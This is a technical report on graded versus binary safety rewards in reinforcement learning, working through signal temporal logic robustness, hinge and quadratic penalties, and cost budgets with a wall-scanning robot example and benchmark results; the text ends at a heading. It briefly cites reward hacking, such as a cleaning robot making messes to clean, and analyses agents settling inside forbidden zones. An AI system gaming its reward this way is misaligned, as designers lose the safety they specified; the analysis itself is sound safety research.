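# Graded and Binary Safety Rewards in Reinforcement Learning, and Whether They Lead Agents to Hover at Safety Limits

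## What are graded and binary safety rewards?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for robots and vehicles whose dynamics are unknown or too hard to express in equations. Most of these machines must also follow safety rules, and one way to teach a rule is to build it into the reward. A binary safety reward depends only on whether the agent kept the rule. A graded safety reward also depends on how far the agent was from breaking or keeping it, so a small violation receives a higher reward than a large one. This partial credit can speed up learning, but an agent rewarded for almost keeping a rule might learn to operate at its limit.

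### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some state (a robot's position and speed, say) and picks an action (a motor command). The next state depends on the current state and the action, usually with some randomness, and the agent does not know the probabilities in advance. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions.

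After each step the agent receives a numerical reward, and the sum of these rewards over a trajectory is the return. If a task has no fixed end, designers shrink later rewards using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its original value. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all the trajectories its policy might produce. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does this by estimating the return for each action in each state, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. The agent corrects these estimates as it learns and favours the action with the highest estimate.

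The task reward is what the agent receives for doing its job, apart from safety. A safety rule is a condition that a trajectory either meets or fails, and good work elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. Once a designer turns the rule into a number and adds it to the task reward, the agent can trade one against the other. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) simulate a three-joint arm that must reach a goal without touching two obstacles. One of the two handmade rewards in their comparison gives the arm 5 for being within 0.2 of the goal, −2 for being inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise. One step at the goal therefore outweighs two steps inside an obstacle, a trade-off that is not part of the instruction to avoid the obstacles. The other handmade reward increases without limit as the arm moves away from each obstacle, so it contains no safety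 limit.

### Signal temporal logic and its two readings

Writing the rule in a formal language is one way to avoid this guesswork. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a language for rules about how measured quantities change over time. Its basic formulas are predicates, comparisons such as "the distance to the wall is at least 1 m" that are true or false at each moment. "And" and "or" combine formulas in the usual way. The operator G ("globally" or "always") requires a formula to hold at every moment in a time window, and F ("finally" or "eventually") requires it to hold at one or more moments in the window.

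Every STL formula has two readings. The Boolean reading is either true or false. The quantitative reading is a number called the robustness, which is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) sets out both readings clause by clause. The table below restates them with each predicate written as h ≥ 0, where h is a measured quantity minus its limit.

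| Formula | True when | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h is zero or more at that moment | the value of h |
| φ and ψ | both are true | the smaller of the two robustness values |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true | the larger of the two |
| G φ over a window | φ is true at every moment of the window | the minimum of φ's robustness over the window |
| F φ over a window | φ is true at some moment of the window | the maximum of φ's robustness over the window |

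"Always" works like an "and" applied over time, so it takes the minimum margin, while "eventually" works like an "or" and takes the maximum. Li and colleagues illustrate the maximum with the rule "eventually s is below 10" and two readings of s, 11 and then 5. The margins are −1 and 5, so the signal satisfies the rule by a margin of 5.

For a single predicate, the sign of the robustness matches the verdict by construction. A minimum is positive exactly when every number in it is positive, which is the condition for "and" and "always" to be true. A maximum is positive exactly when at least one number in it is positive, which is the condition for "or" and "eventually" to be true. The sign therefore matches the verdict for the whole formula, however deeply it is nested.

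The size of the robustness value also indicates how much noise a trajectory can tolerate. Suppose that h is a true distance and that noise shifts the signal by less than 0.3 at every moment. Each predicate value then changes by less than 0.3, as does any minimum or maximum of such values, so a trajectory with robustness 0.3 still keeps the rule. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, use this idea to define the degree of robustness as the largest disturbance that a signal can tolerate before its verdict changes. They picture it as the radius of a tube around the signal. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning*, also describe robustness as the distance from unsatisfiability, and extend the idea from shifts in space to shifts in time.

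The recursive formulas sometimes underestimate that largest disturbance, but they never overestimate it. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that sits at 0 and a rule that it must always be either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two intervals together cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal could move by almost 2 in either direction. The formulas return 1 because each interval taken alone has an edge at distance 1. They also prove that the result is exact when the signal satisfies a rule that uses only "always" and "and", as most instructions to keep clear of something do.

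Units cause more trouble in practice, I would argue the formulas' neatness hides it.

 

Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, balance a pole on a moving cart under the rule that the cart must always stay within 0.1 of the centre and the pole within 12° of upright. The robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it can never exceed 0.1. If angles are in degrees, a centred cart would score the full 0.1 even if the pole leaned at 11.9°. If they are in radians, the pole could still lean by about 6° without lowering the robustness. A trajectory can thus have the highest possible robustness while one of its quantities is very close to its limit.

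A margin of exactly zero can count as either keeping or breaking the rule. Fainekos and Pappas point out that zero doesn't determine which, because a point on the boundary of a set has distance zero whether or not the boundary belongs to the set. Aksaray and colleagues write their predicates with a strict "less than", so a signal on the boundary breaks the rule. Kapoor and colleagues count a robustness of zero or more as satisfaction, and Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, likewise treat a predicate as true at zero. In this report, zero counts as keeping the rule, so an agent can stop exactly at the limit. Under the strict convention, an agent drawn to the limit could keep getting closer but would break the rule by reaching it.

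### Five steps beside a wall

For example, a robot must stay at least 1 m from a wall for five time steps. In STL, the rule is G (d ≥ 1) over the five steps, where d is the distance in metres. The margin at each step is d − 1, and the robustness is the smallest of the five margins. The binary reward is 1 if the robot keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it.

| Trajectory | Distances (m) | Margins (m) | Binary reward | Graded reward |
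|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps well clear | 1.60, 1.50, 1.45, 1.50, 1.60 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Grazes the limit | 1.60, 1.30, 1.00, 1.30, 1.60 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.00, 0.30, 0.60 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Breaks it by 5 cm | 1.60, 1.25, 0.95, 1.25, 1.60 | 0.60, 0.25, −0.05, 0.25, 0.60 | 0 | −0.05 |

The binary reward is the same for the robot that keeps well clear of the limit and the one that grazes it, while their graded rewards differ by 0.45. Going 5 cm too close removes the whole binary reward but lowers the graded one by only 0.05, the same as moving 5 cm closer anywhere else. A robot that drove into the wall would get a graded reward of −1, far below that of the near miss, but both would get a binary reward of 0.

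The graded reward depends only on the worst moment. A robot that spent all five steps at 0.95 m would score −0.05, the same as the robot that dipped to that distance once.

Over many trajectories, the binary reward averages to the satisfaction probability, so a policy that keeps the rule nine times in ten gets an average of 0.9. The graded reward averages to the expected robustness, in metres. Another possible grading is a hinge penalty, which grows with the size of a violation and is zero whenever the agent keeps the rule. It would give the three trajectories 0, 0 and −0.05. Like robustness, it gives partial credit for near misses, but it does not reward extra clearance.

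### From monitoring to training

Robustness was first used as a measurement. Fainekos and Pappas illustrate the need for it with two signals and a rule that whenever the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. Both signals satisfy the rule, but one does so by such a small margin that a little bounded noise could make it fail. A yes-or-no monitor gives the same result for both. One use they propose is testing electronic circuits, where an engineer has only sampled values from a simulation and wants to know whether the continuous signal also satisfies the specification between samples. It does if the robustness at the samples is larger than the most the signal can change between them. In this kind of work, robustness is only measured, and the system under test does not adapt to raise it.

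That changed when researchers made the number an objective. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) compare two learning problems for a system with unknown, random dynamics. One is to find the policy with the highest satisfaction probability, and the other is to find the policy with the highest expected robustness. They present the robustness problem as new and argue for it partly because it helps the agent search. Early in training, an agent may never keep a demanding rule. The binary reward is then always zero, so the agent is in effect searching at random, whereas robustness gives what they call "partial credit" to trajectories that come close, which guides the search. If no policy can keep the rule, all policies are equally good by the binary standard, but maximising robustness still selects one that comes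 as close as possible.

Robustness is difficult to use in Q-learning, which maximises a sum of step-by-step rewards, because it is a minimum or maximum over a whole trajectory and has no value until the trajectory is long enough to judge. Jones and colleagues waited for each episode to end before updating the estimates. Aksaray and colleagues replaced the objective with an approximation that can be split into immediate rewards, and included the agent's recent history in its state, since the right move can depend on where it has already been. At the end of 2016, Li and colleagues used a simpler method, which gave the robustness as a single reward at the end of the trajectory. They applied it to tasks with continuous states and actions, including one in which a real robot arm learned to place toast. Their variant of temporal logic does not require time bounds, but its robustness has the same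 minimum-and-maximum structure.

Part of the appeal was protection against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designer did not intend. Li and colleagues repeat a standard example, a cleaning robot that makes a mess in order to clean it up, and Kapoor and colleagues give the same motive. A formula that states the rule exactly leaves less room for reward hacking than a handmade score. But the formula's verdict differs from its robustness, and an agent in training responds to whichever one the designer uses as the reward.

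### What hovering could mean

The worry about partial credit comes from the same feature that Jones and colleagues count as an advantage. If breaking the rule by 5 cm earns almost as much as keeping it, the agent has little incentive to correct the last 5 cm. Training might then bring the agent up to the limit and leave it there.

Taken on its own, a graded robustness reward pulls the agent towards the limit only from the unsafe side. Inside the limit, the reward keeps rising with the margin. In the cart-pole task of Kapoor and colleagues, robustness is highest at the centre of the track, and the distance-based reward of Jagabathula and colleagues also peaks at the centre of the safe region. A binary reward, by contrast, is the same with 45 cm of clearance as with none. Part of the worry remains, though. A graded reward has no jump at the limit, so a modest gain elsewhere may be enough to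 outweigh a small violation, and an agent whose training ends early may stop among the near misses that earned it partial credit.

People could also mean quite different behaviours by "hovering", and the evidence for one is not evidence for another.

An agent may stay just inside the limit, following the rule every time but with a very small margin. This hovering can be measured from the distribution of robustness over many trajectories from the trained policy. Jones and colleagues drew such histograms from 500 simulated trials per policy. Small positive values don't establish hovering on their own, because the agent may have had no room for a larger margin. In a corridor 2.10 m wide, a robot that must stay 1 m from both walls can have a margin of at most 5 cm, and a robot that achieves this is not hovering in a meaningful sense. A test for hovering should therefore compare the measured margin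 with the largest margin available, ideally at the same level of task reward.

Repeated near misses are a different failure, in which the agent often breaks the rule by a small amount. Average robustness is a poor measure of this. A policy that always breaks the wall rule by 5 cm has an average of −0.05, the same as a policy that clears the limit by 45 cm half the time and breaks it by 55 cm the other half. Distinguishing these policies requires both the satisfaction probability and the sizes of the violations. The number of unsafe steps in each trajectory also matters, because the minimum over the trajectory doesn't show it.

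The last behaviour is using up a cost budget. Some training methods give the agent this budget, which is the largest expected total safety cost that the learning problem allows. An experimenter can detect the behaviour by comparing the average cost per trajectory with the budget, then changing the budget and checking whether the average cost changes with it. An agent can use up its budget without staying near the limit. For example, with a budget of one unsafe step per trajectory, a robot could keep 2 m from the wall for four steps and drive straight into it on the fifth.

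## Where does the best policy settle when the task pulls towards the limit?

An agent has a reason to approach a safety limit when it could earn more task reward beyond it. Safety benchmarks often create this conflict on purpose. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reward a simulated robot for running around a wide circle but require it to stay inside a smaller region. When Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, trained an agent on a similar task with no penalty for leaving the region, it orbited outside the boundary for the whole episode. Once there is a penalty, its shape largely determines where the agent settles, as an example with a single decision can show.

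### One robot, one distance

In a simple version of the wall example, the robot must stay at least 1 m from the wall. It chooses a distance d once and stays there, and nothing is random. Its margin is m = d − 1. The robot scans the wall for cracks, which it does better the closer it gets, so the task reward is set to −d²/2, or −(m + 1)²/2 in terms of the margin. This reward is highest at m = −1, where the robot touches the wall and is 1 m inside the forbidden zone.

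As the robot moves away from the wall, it loses task reward at a rate of m + 1 per metre, where m is the margin. The rate is 0 at the wall, 1 at the limit and 1.5 at a margin of 0.5. Under a graded safety term, the robot keeps moving outwards as long as its safety reward rises faster than its task reward falls.

Unlike a graded penalty, a binary penalty subtracts the same amount, B, whenever m is below 0, however far the robot has crossed the limit. If the robot crosses, it does best to go right up to the wall, for a total of −B. On the safe side, extra clearance adds no safety reward and reduces task reward, so the best choice is the limit itself, for a total of −1/2. The robot therefore settles at m = 0 if B exceeds 1/2 and at m = −1 if B is smaller. It never chooses a positive margin, however large B is. A binary reward of B for keeping the rule leads to the same choice, since it differs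 from the penalty only by adding B to every option.

Full robustness adds λm, where the weight λ is the reward per metre of margin. The robot increases its margin until the task reward falls by λ per metre, which happens when m + 1 = λ, or m = λ − 1. With λ = 0.8, it stands 20 cm inside the forbidden zone. More training won't fix this, because the violation is part of the best policy. With λ = 1.5, the robot keeps a margin of 50 cm, and only λ = 1 puts it on the limit.

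The 1 m in the rule has no effect on this choice. The safety term λm equals λd − λ, so the limit only subtracts the same constant from every option. If the rule changed to 2 m, a robot with λ = 1.5 would stay 1.5 m from the wall and would now be breaking the rule by half a metre. (With several conditions the limits matter again, because they determine which margin is the smallest.) Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to weighted sums in deep learning generally, because the weight sets a trade-off and not the level a quantity must reach. In one of their experiments, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. Every weight in their sweep either fell short of 70% or overshot it and reduced accuracy.

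The hinge penalty, λ·min(0, m), has the same slope as robustness on the unsafe side and is flat on the safe side. If λ is below 1, the robot stops at λ − 1, as it does under robustness. If λ is 1 or more, the robot stops at the limit, m = 0, however large λ is, because the safety term stops increasing there and further clearance would still reduce the task reward by 1 per metre.

Capping robustness at a positive value c moves this corner inwards. The safety term becomes λ·min(m, c), and the robot reaches a margin of c if λ is at least 1 + c, the rate at which task reward falls at that margin. If λ is smaller, the robot stops at a margin of λ − 1. The hinge is the special case c = 0.

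A quadratic penalty subtracts (λ/2)m² from the reward for violations and nothing otherwise. Backing away reduces the penalty at a rate of λ times the depth of the violation, which falls to zero as the robot nears the limit. At the limit, the task reward still rises by 1 per metre as the robot moves closer. The two rates balance at m = −1/(1 + λ), which is a violation for every finite λ. The robot settles 10 cm too close when λ is 9 and 1 cm too close when λ is 99.

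The table shows these results for weak and strong settings. The weak binary and hinge penalties are set to 80% of the minimum that holds the robot at the limit, and the strong ones to 150%. The other graded terms use the same weights as the hinge, and the cap c is 0.3.

| Safety term | Added to the task reward | Best margin | Weak (B = 0.4, λ = 0.8) | Strong (B = 0.75, λ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
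| Binary penalty | −B if m < 0 | 0 if B > 1/2; −1 if B < 1/2 | −1 | 0 |
| Full robustness | λm | λ − 1 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hinge penalty | λ·min(0, m) | 0 if λ ≥ 1; otherwise λ − 1 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Quadratic penalty | −(λ/2)m² if m < 0 | −1/(1 + λ) | −0.56 | −0.4 |
| Robustness capped at c | λ·min(m, c) | c if λ ≥ 1 + c; otherwise λ − 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

With either a strong binary penalty or a strong hinge, the robot settles exactly on the limit. Both penalties are flat on the safe side, so the task pulls the robot all the way to the limit. Partial credit for near misses therefore doesn't cause the hovering in this example. Full robustness is graded on both sides of the limit and is the only term in the table whose margin keeps growing with its weight.

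Partial credit changes how a weak penalty fails. If the designer sets the hinge 1% below its threshold, the robot stands 1 cm too close, whereas setting B 1% below its threshold makes the robot drive up to the wall. By the Boolean reading, both robots break the rule and would never stop breaking it. The centimetre is trivial if harm begins only at contact with the wall, but serious if the limit marks the edge of a drop.

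The two thresholds also depend on different things. The hinge weight has to match the slope of the task reward at the limit, while the binary penalty has to exceed the total reward the robot could gain by crossing it. If the limit were D metres from the wall, the hinge would need a weight of D and the binary penalty a size of D²/2. These come to 0.2 and 0.02 at 20 cm, and to 3 and 4.5 at 3 m. A small B is enough to stop an agent that has little to gain by crossing, but B has to be much larger when large violations earn a lot of reward.

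None of the strong settings would still work after a large change in the task. If the designer doubled the task reward and left the safety terms alone, the robot would end up at −0.25 under full robustness, the hinge or capped robustness, and back at the wall under the binary penalty.

### Exact and inexact penalties

In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the best solution to the penalised problem is also the best solution that respects the constraint. It is inexact if the two agree only as the weight goes to infinity. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) calls the smallest weight that works the least exact penalty parameter. For the robot with the hinge penalty, this weight is 1. *A Path Algorithm for Constrained Estimation* (2011) gives the usual hinge form, which adds a multiple of max{0, h} for a constraint h ≤ 0, and states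 that in convex problems the penalised and constrained solutions coincide under standard conditions. Roughly, a problem is convex if each further step towards the point where the task reward is highest gains less than the one before, as happens with the robot.

The weight an exact penalty needs is related to the Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best permitted task reward would rise if the designer relaxed the limit slightly. Letting the robot stand 1 cm closer would raise its best permitted reward by about 0.01, so the multiplier is 1 per metre, the same as the hinge's threshold. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) extends this to control over many time steps, stating that any solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one if the weight is at least as large as the multiplier.

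Zhang and colleagues brought the result into safe reinforcement learning. They apply a hinge to the amount by which a policy's expected total cost exceeds its allowed level, and prove that the penalised and constrained problems have the same best solutions when the hinge's weight is at or above the largest multiplier. A weight strictly above that multiplier is a better choice. If the task gave a reward of exactly 1 per metre at every distance, a hinge with a weight of 1 would leave the robot indifferent between staying at the limit and violating it by any amount.

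*CSPO* (2026), which proposes another safe reinforcement learning method, notes that smooth penalties such as the quadratic typically need an infinite weight to match the constrained problem, and that only certain penalties with a corner can match it at a finite weight. A finite weight can be enough because the corner lets the penalty's slope jump at the limit from zero to a value larger than the task's pull. Researchers still choose the quadratic, partly because smooth functions are easier to optimise. For instance, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) uses a squared penalty in its main reinforcement learning method and the hinge for problems that are already non-smooth.

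In *Sample-wise Constrained Learning via a Sequential Penalty Approach*, Lanzillotta, Albisani and colleagues (2026) compared the two penalty shapes outside reinforcement learning. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits while requiring it to redraw each image with an error of at most 0.01. In the runs compared here, the penalty weight grew by 1% after each of 250 passes through the data, to about twelve times its starting value. A hinge penalty with a starting weight of 50 kept 72.7% of the training images within the limit, with a classification accuracy of 97.5%. A quadratic penalty with a starting weight of 10,000 kept 64.6% within it, with an accuracy of 97.2%. The average violation was almost identical (0.000083 and 0.000085), so the quadratic penalty spread smaller violations over more images. The researchers attribute this to the quadratic penalty's slope fading near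 the limit, the same effect that leaves the robot slightly too close.

The same experiment includes a counterpart to full robustness, a fixed weight on the error itself, which rewards the network for lowering the error even when it is already below 0.01. With a weight of 10, only 16.8% of training images met the limit. With a weight of 1,000, 85.2% did, and the average error fell to 0.0064. With a hinge penalty whose weight grew by 2% per pass, 84.2% met it, but the average error was 0.0077, closer to the limit. Lanzillotta and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't push the error much lower than the rule requires. On new images, however, the hinge's share of satisfied images dropped to 74.6%, while the fixed weight's share dropped only to 82.5%, with slightly higher classification accuracy. Extra clearance that looks wasteful in training may keep the network within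 the limit when conditions change, although two settings on one image task are weak evidence for this.

An exact penalty can lose its exactness if someone smooths the corner to help the optimiser. Suppose the robot's hinge has a weight of 1.5, and a quadratic piece replaces the last 10 cm before the limit. The slope now fades over those 10 cm, and the robot settles about 6 cm too close, although a sharp hinge of the same weight would have held it at the limit. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) analyses this kind of linear-quadratic penalty and concludes that its solution meets the constraint only to within a small tolerance.

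Adding a small binary penalty to a graded one can move the best policy back to the limit. The documentation of optiseek, an optimisation software package, suggests combining a moderate quadratic penalty with a small fixed penalty for each violated constraint when the quadratic weight would otherwise have to approach infinity. With a quadratic weight of 9, the robot gains only 0.05 in total by standing 10 cm too close instead of at the limit, so any fixed penalty above 0.05 is enough to bring it back. With a hinge or full robustness reward at the weak weight of 0.8, the robot gains just 0.02 from its 20 cm violation, so the fixed penalty can be even smaller. A binary penalty on its own would have to exceed 0.5. The combination needs less because the graded part already removes the incentive for deep violations, leaving the fixed penalty to prevent only shallow ones.

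### When deeper violations pay more

Under a weak graded reward, the best policy settles where the penalty balances the gain from going further. This depends on the task having diminishing returns, and the robot does gain less from each further step towards the wall. In other tasks, each further step might gain more than the last. For example, a vehicle may save almost no distance by cutting slightly into a restricted area, but avoid the whole detour by driving straight through.

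In a small example from Ramirez and colleagues, an agent chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. Its task loss, which it tries to minimize, is cos x, and its risk is sin x, which must not exceed a limit, say 0.6. Raising x lowers the loss and raises the risk, so the best permitted choice is at the limit, with a risk of exactly 0.6 and a loss of 0.8.

Adding the risk to the loss with a weight of c is the counterpart of full robustness. For any c below 1, the agent takes the maximum risk of 1 and breaks the limit by 0.4. For any c above 1, it takes no risk, which gives it the largest possible margin, 0.6, but the worst possible task loss. No weight puts it near the limit. The point where marginal gain equals marginal cost still exists, but here it is the worst choice available, because moving away from it in either direction lowers the total loss.

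A hinge penalty can still make the policy settle at the limit in this example, but the multiplier, 0.75, is no longer a reliable guide to the weight it needs. At the maximum risk, the task loss is zero and the penalty is 0.4 times the weight, so the total stays below the permitted loss of 0.8 until the weight reaches 2. Between 0.75 and 2, the limit is better than any nearby choice but worse than the maximum risk. The definition in *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* allows this, since it requires only that the constrained solution be the best in its neighbourhood. An agent that begins training near the limit might stay there, while one that explores more widely might discover that a large violation gives a lower total loss. At a weight of 1.9, the second agent would then exceed the limit by the full 0.4, as it would under a weak binary penalty.

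Ramirez and colleagues exclude penalties that apply only to violations from their criticism, and the example supports that exception. The example also shows that a designer can't assume a graded penalty set slightly too low will cause only slight violations. That assumption holds for the scanning robot but fails for a task in which the large violations are the ones that increase the agent's total reward.

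### When the task does not pull

If the task reward is the same at every distance, the binary reward makes all safe distances equally good, so where the robot settles depends on where it started and how it explored. A robot that begins training 3 m from the wall may stay there, while one that begins in contact and backs away may stop at the limit, where the penalty ends. Noise in the robot's movements would make the limit a worse place to stand, because a robot exactly on it would sometimes cross it and be penalized.

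The hinge and quadratic penalties leave the same tie, and robustness capped at c leaves a tie among all margins of c or more. Full robustness leaves no tie, and the best policy takes the robot as far from the limit as it can go.

The same applies when researchers write the whole job into one STL formula, because no separate task reward remains. Li and colleagues trained their simulated arm this way, with the goal and the obstacles in a single formula. Suppose the scanner must be within 1.3 m of the wall to work, and the formula requires both this and the 1 m clearance. The binary reward is the same everywhere between 1 m and 1.3 m. Robustness is the smaller of the two margins, so it is highest at 1.15 m, where the robot has 15 cm to spare on each side. The task still limits how far away the robot can stand, but it no longer pulls the robot up against the safety limit.

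A task can also pull the agent away from the limit. If scanning worked best at 3 m, which gives a margin of 2 m, the binary, hinge and quadratic penalties would all leave the robot there. Full robustness with a weight of 0.8 would push it out to 3.8 m, reducing its task reward by 0.32 for clearance that the rule doesn't require. So an experiment can show comfortable margins under a binary reward merely because its task didn't pull the agent towards the limit.

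### The same shapes in a benchmark

The CRAX benchmark, which appeared in June 2026, uses several of these shapes. It has eight simulated tasks for robots such as a humanoid, a six-legged walker and a jointed arm, and each task gives a safety cost at every step along with the task reward.

| Task | What incurs a cost | Shape of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Moving faster than a speed limit | Binary by default; a hinge version also exists |
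| Height | Rising above a maximum height | Hinge |
| Pathway | A foot inside a hazard zone | Quadratic in the depth, plus a charge for falling |
| Goal and Push | Touching a solid obstacle | Binary |
| Goal and Push | Entering a hazard zone | Hinge for cylindrical zones, binary for cubic ones |
| Circle | Leaving the permitted region | Binary, with hazard costs added at higher levels |
| Reach | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | Binary for each hazard |
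| Lift | A restricted foot touching the floor | Binary for each foot |

Tomilin and colleagues call the Height cost a soft hinge, but its formula keeps the sharp corner and only rescales the slope. The Pathway cost has no corner, and its slope fades at the edge of the hazard zone, so an agent that gains by cutting across the zone has little reason to avoid the outermost part. All the costs in the table are flat on the safe side of the limit, so none of them rewards the agent for keeping extra distance from it.

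Most of the algorithms that Tomilin and colleagues tested receive these costs together with a cost budget, but PPOCost subtracts the costs from the task reward with a fixed weight of 1, as in the robot example. Its results varied widely even among tasks with binary costs. On the easiest Velocity task, the average cost per episode was 1,153 for an agent that ignored costs and 1.0 for PPOCost. On the middle level of Lift, PPOCost lowered the average cost only from 59.1 to 56.7, and the task reward barely changed, from 17.0 to 16.3.

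These results roughly fit the one-decision example if the binary cost was above its threshold in Velocity and below it in Lift. The fit is loose because the costs build up over many steps and the agents may not have found their best policies. On the easiest Circle task, where the only cost is for leaving the region, PPOCost ended in between. Its average cost fell from 45.0 to 11.9, and its task reward fell from 127.0 to 103.8. How close the agent stayed to the boundary while inside the region can't be determined from these totals. In Velocity, PPOCost also lost more than half of the task reward, so the humanoid may have been walking well below the speed limit, whereas the best policy in the robot example would go right up to it.

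## Does a cost budget itself draw the best policy to the limit?

Every penalty in the previous section needs a weight, and the right weight depends on how much the agent gains by breaking the rule. Many safe reinforcement learning methods give the agent a cost budget instead, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most task reward without exceeding it. Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. Each step brings a task reward r and a safety cost c, and the agent must

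maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d,

where E is the average over trajectories, γ is the discount factor and d is the budget. The cost can be binary, such as 1 for each step inside a hazard, or graded, such as the depth of the intrusion.

For example, suppose a robot can take a safe route, which earns 8 and has no safety cost, or a risky route, which earns 10 but crosses a hazard at a cost of 1. The budget is 0.25, and there is no discounting. If the robot takes the risky route with probability p, it earns 8 + 2p on average at an expected cost of p. The best policy within the budget therefore takes the risky route a quarter of the time and earns 8.5 on average. No fixed penalty for crossing the hazard makes this policy the only best one. If the penalty is below 2, it is best to always take the risky route. If it is above 2, it is best to always take the safe route, and at exactly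 2 all values of p are equally good.

### Why the best policy spends the whole budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this result, which they call boundary optimality. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and compares all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. If at least one policy is within the budget, and every policy that would be best without a budget exceeds it, then every policy that is best within the budget has an expected cost of exactly d.

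The proof relies on occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is a table of the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps counting for less because of the discount factor. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each entry times the reward for that state and action, rescaled by a constant. Expected cost is calculated the same way, so averaging two policies' tables also averages their expected rewards and costs.

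A policy that chooses actions in each state in the proportions shown in the averaged table will always produce that table. This isn't the same as averaging the two policies' action probabilities state by state. If one policy visits a junction nine times as often as the other, its choices there have nine times the weight in an equal mixture.

Suppose policy A is the best within the budget but has a cost below d. Let B be a policy that would be best without the budget, so by assumption its cost exceeds d. B must have a strictly higher expected reward than A, because otherwise A would be best even without the budget while staying within it, and the conditions rule that out. Mixing a small enough share of B into A raises the expected reward and keeps the cost within the budget, so A can't be the best policy within it.

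The largest share of the higher-cost policy that fits within the budget is the unused budget divided by the difference in cost between the two policies. With a budget of 0.25, a robot that takes the risky route 10% of the time, for a reward of 8.2 and a cost of 0.1, has 0.15 unused. Always taking the risky route costs 0.9 more, so the largest share is 0.15 divided by 0.9, or one sixth. Mixing in that share raises the cost to 0.25 and the reward to 8.5.

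Both conditions on the budget matter, and so does the freedom to mix routes. If the risky route were worth only 7, the safe route would be best even without a budget, and the robot would have no reason to use any of it. The budget only sets an upper limit, and the task reward draws the robot towards that limit, as in the one-decision example. If the robot had to follow the same route every time, it would have to choose the safe one, earning 8 and leaving the whole budget unused. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this last restriction, since their result carries over to a neural network policy only if the network can represent a policy as good as the best one overall.

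The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the cost, so graded and binary costs both lead to full use of the budget, but the resulting behaviour can be very different. Suppose that the wall-scanning robot from the previous section can choose its distance at random. With a hinge cost and a budget of 0.1 m, its best policy is to stand 10 cm too close every time. With a binary cost and a budget of 0.1, its best policy is to stand exactly on the limit nine times in ten and go right up to the wall one time in ten, because a deep violation has the same cost as a shallow one and earns more reward.

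### An update that raises the cost

The theorem describes the best policy, which a trained agent may not reach. Fan and colleagues argue that existing algorithms often settle well under the budget because they only check whether the policy exceeds it. Their algorithm, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient, steers the policy towards the budget from both sides.

It starts from two gradients, the directions in which small changes to the policy's parameters would increase expected reward and expected cost fastest. The algorithm first removes from the reward gradient the part that lies along the cost gradient. What remains improves the reward while leaving the cost unchanged, to a first approximation. It then adds a step along the cost gradient, with a size proportional to the gap between the current cost and the budget. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the update is

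g_r⊥ − η (J_c − d) g_c / ‖g_c‖,

where g_r⊥ is the trimmed reward gradient, g_c is the cost gradient, J_c is the expected cost and η sets the strength of the second step. When the policy is over budget, the second step reduces the cost. When the policy is safer than required, the same step increases it.

For an idealised version with exact gradients, Fan and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks to zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the cost gradient never vanishes, but it doesn't assume that spending the budget is worthwhile. Suppose the risky route is worth only 7. This robot has a single probability to adjust, so it can't change its reward without changing its cost, and only the second step has any effect. The update would raise the use of the risky route to 25% and lower the average reward from 8 to 7.75. This is consistent with the paper's optimality claim, which applies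 only when the policy that training reaches is also the best among nearby policies within the budget. The algorithm can therefore draw a policy to the budget even when the task's rewards don't favour spending it.

The experiment covers one task from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments. In the task, a small robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Fan and colleagues compare their algorithm with CRPO, which switches between improving reward and reducing cost depending on whether the policy is over budget, and ESPO, which combines the reward and cost gradients according to how they relate. Their algorithm earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the budget, while the other two kept their costs well below it. They present the results as a graph and give no figures in the text for the budget, rewards or costs. They caution that one task doesn't establish a general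 ranking.

The paper's main measure, boundary proximity, is the absolute difference between the average cost and the budget. A policy that exceeds the budget by 2 therefore scores the same as one that stays 2 below it. Treating a smaller value as better makes sense only if leaving part of the budget unused is a drawback.

### The budget and the hazard are different limits

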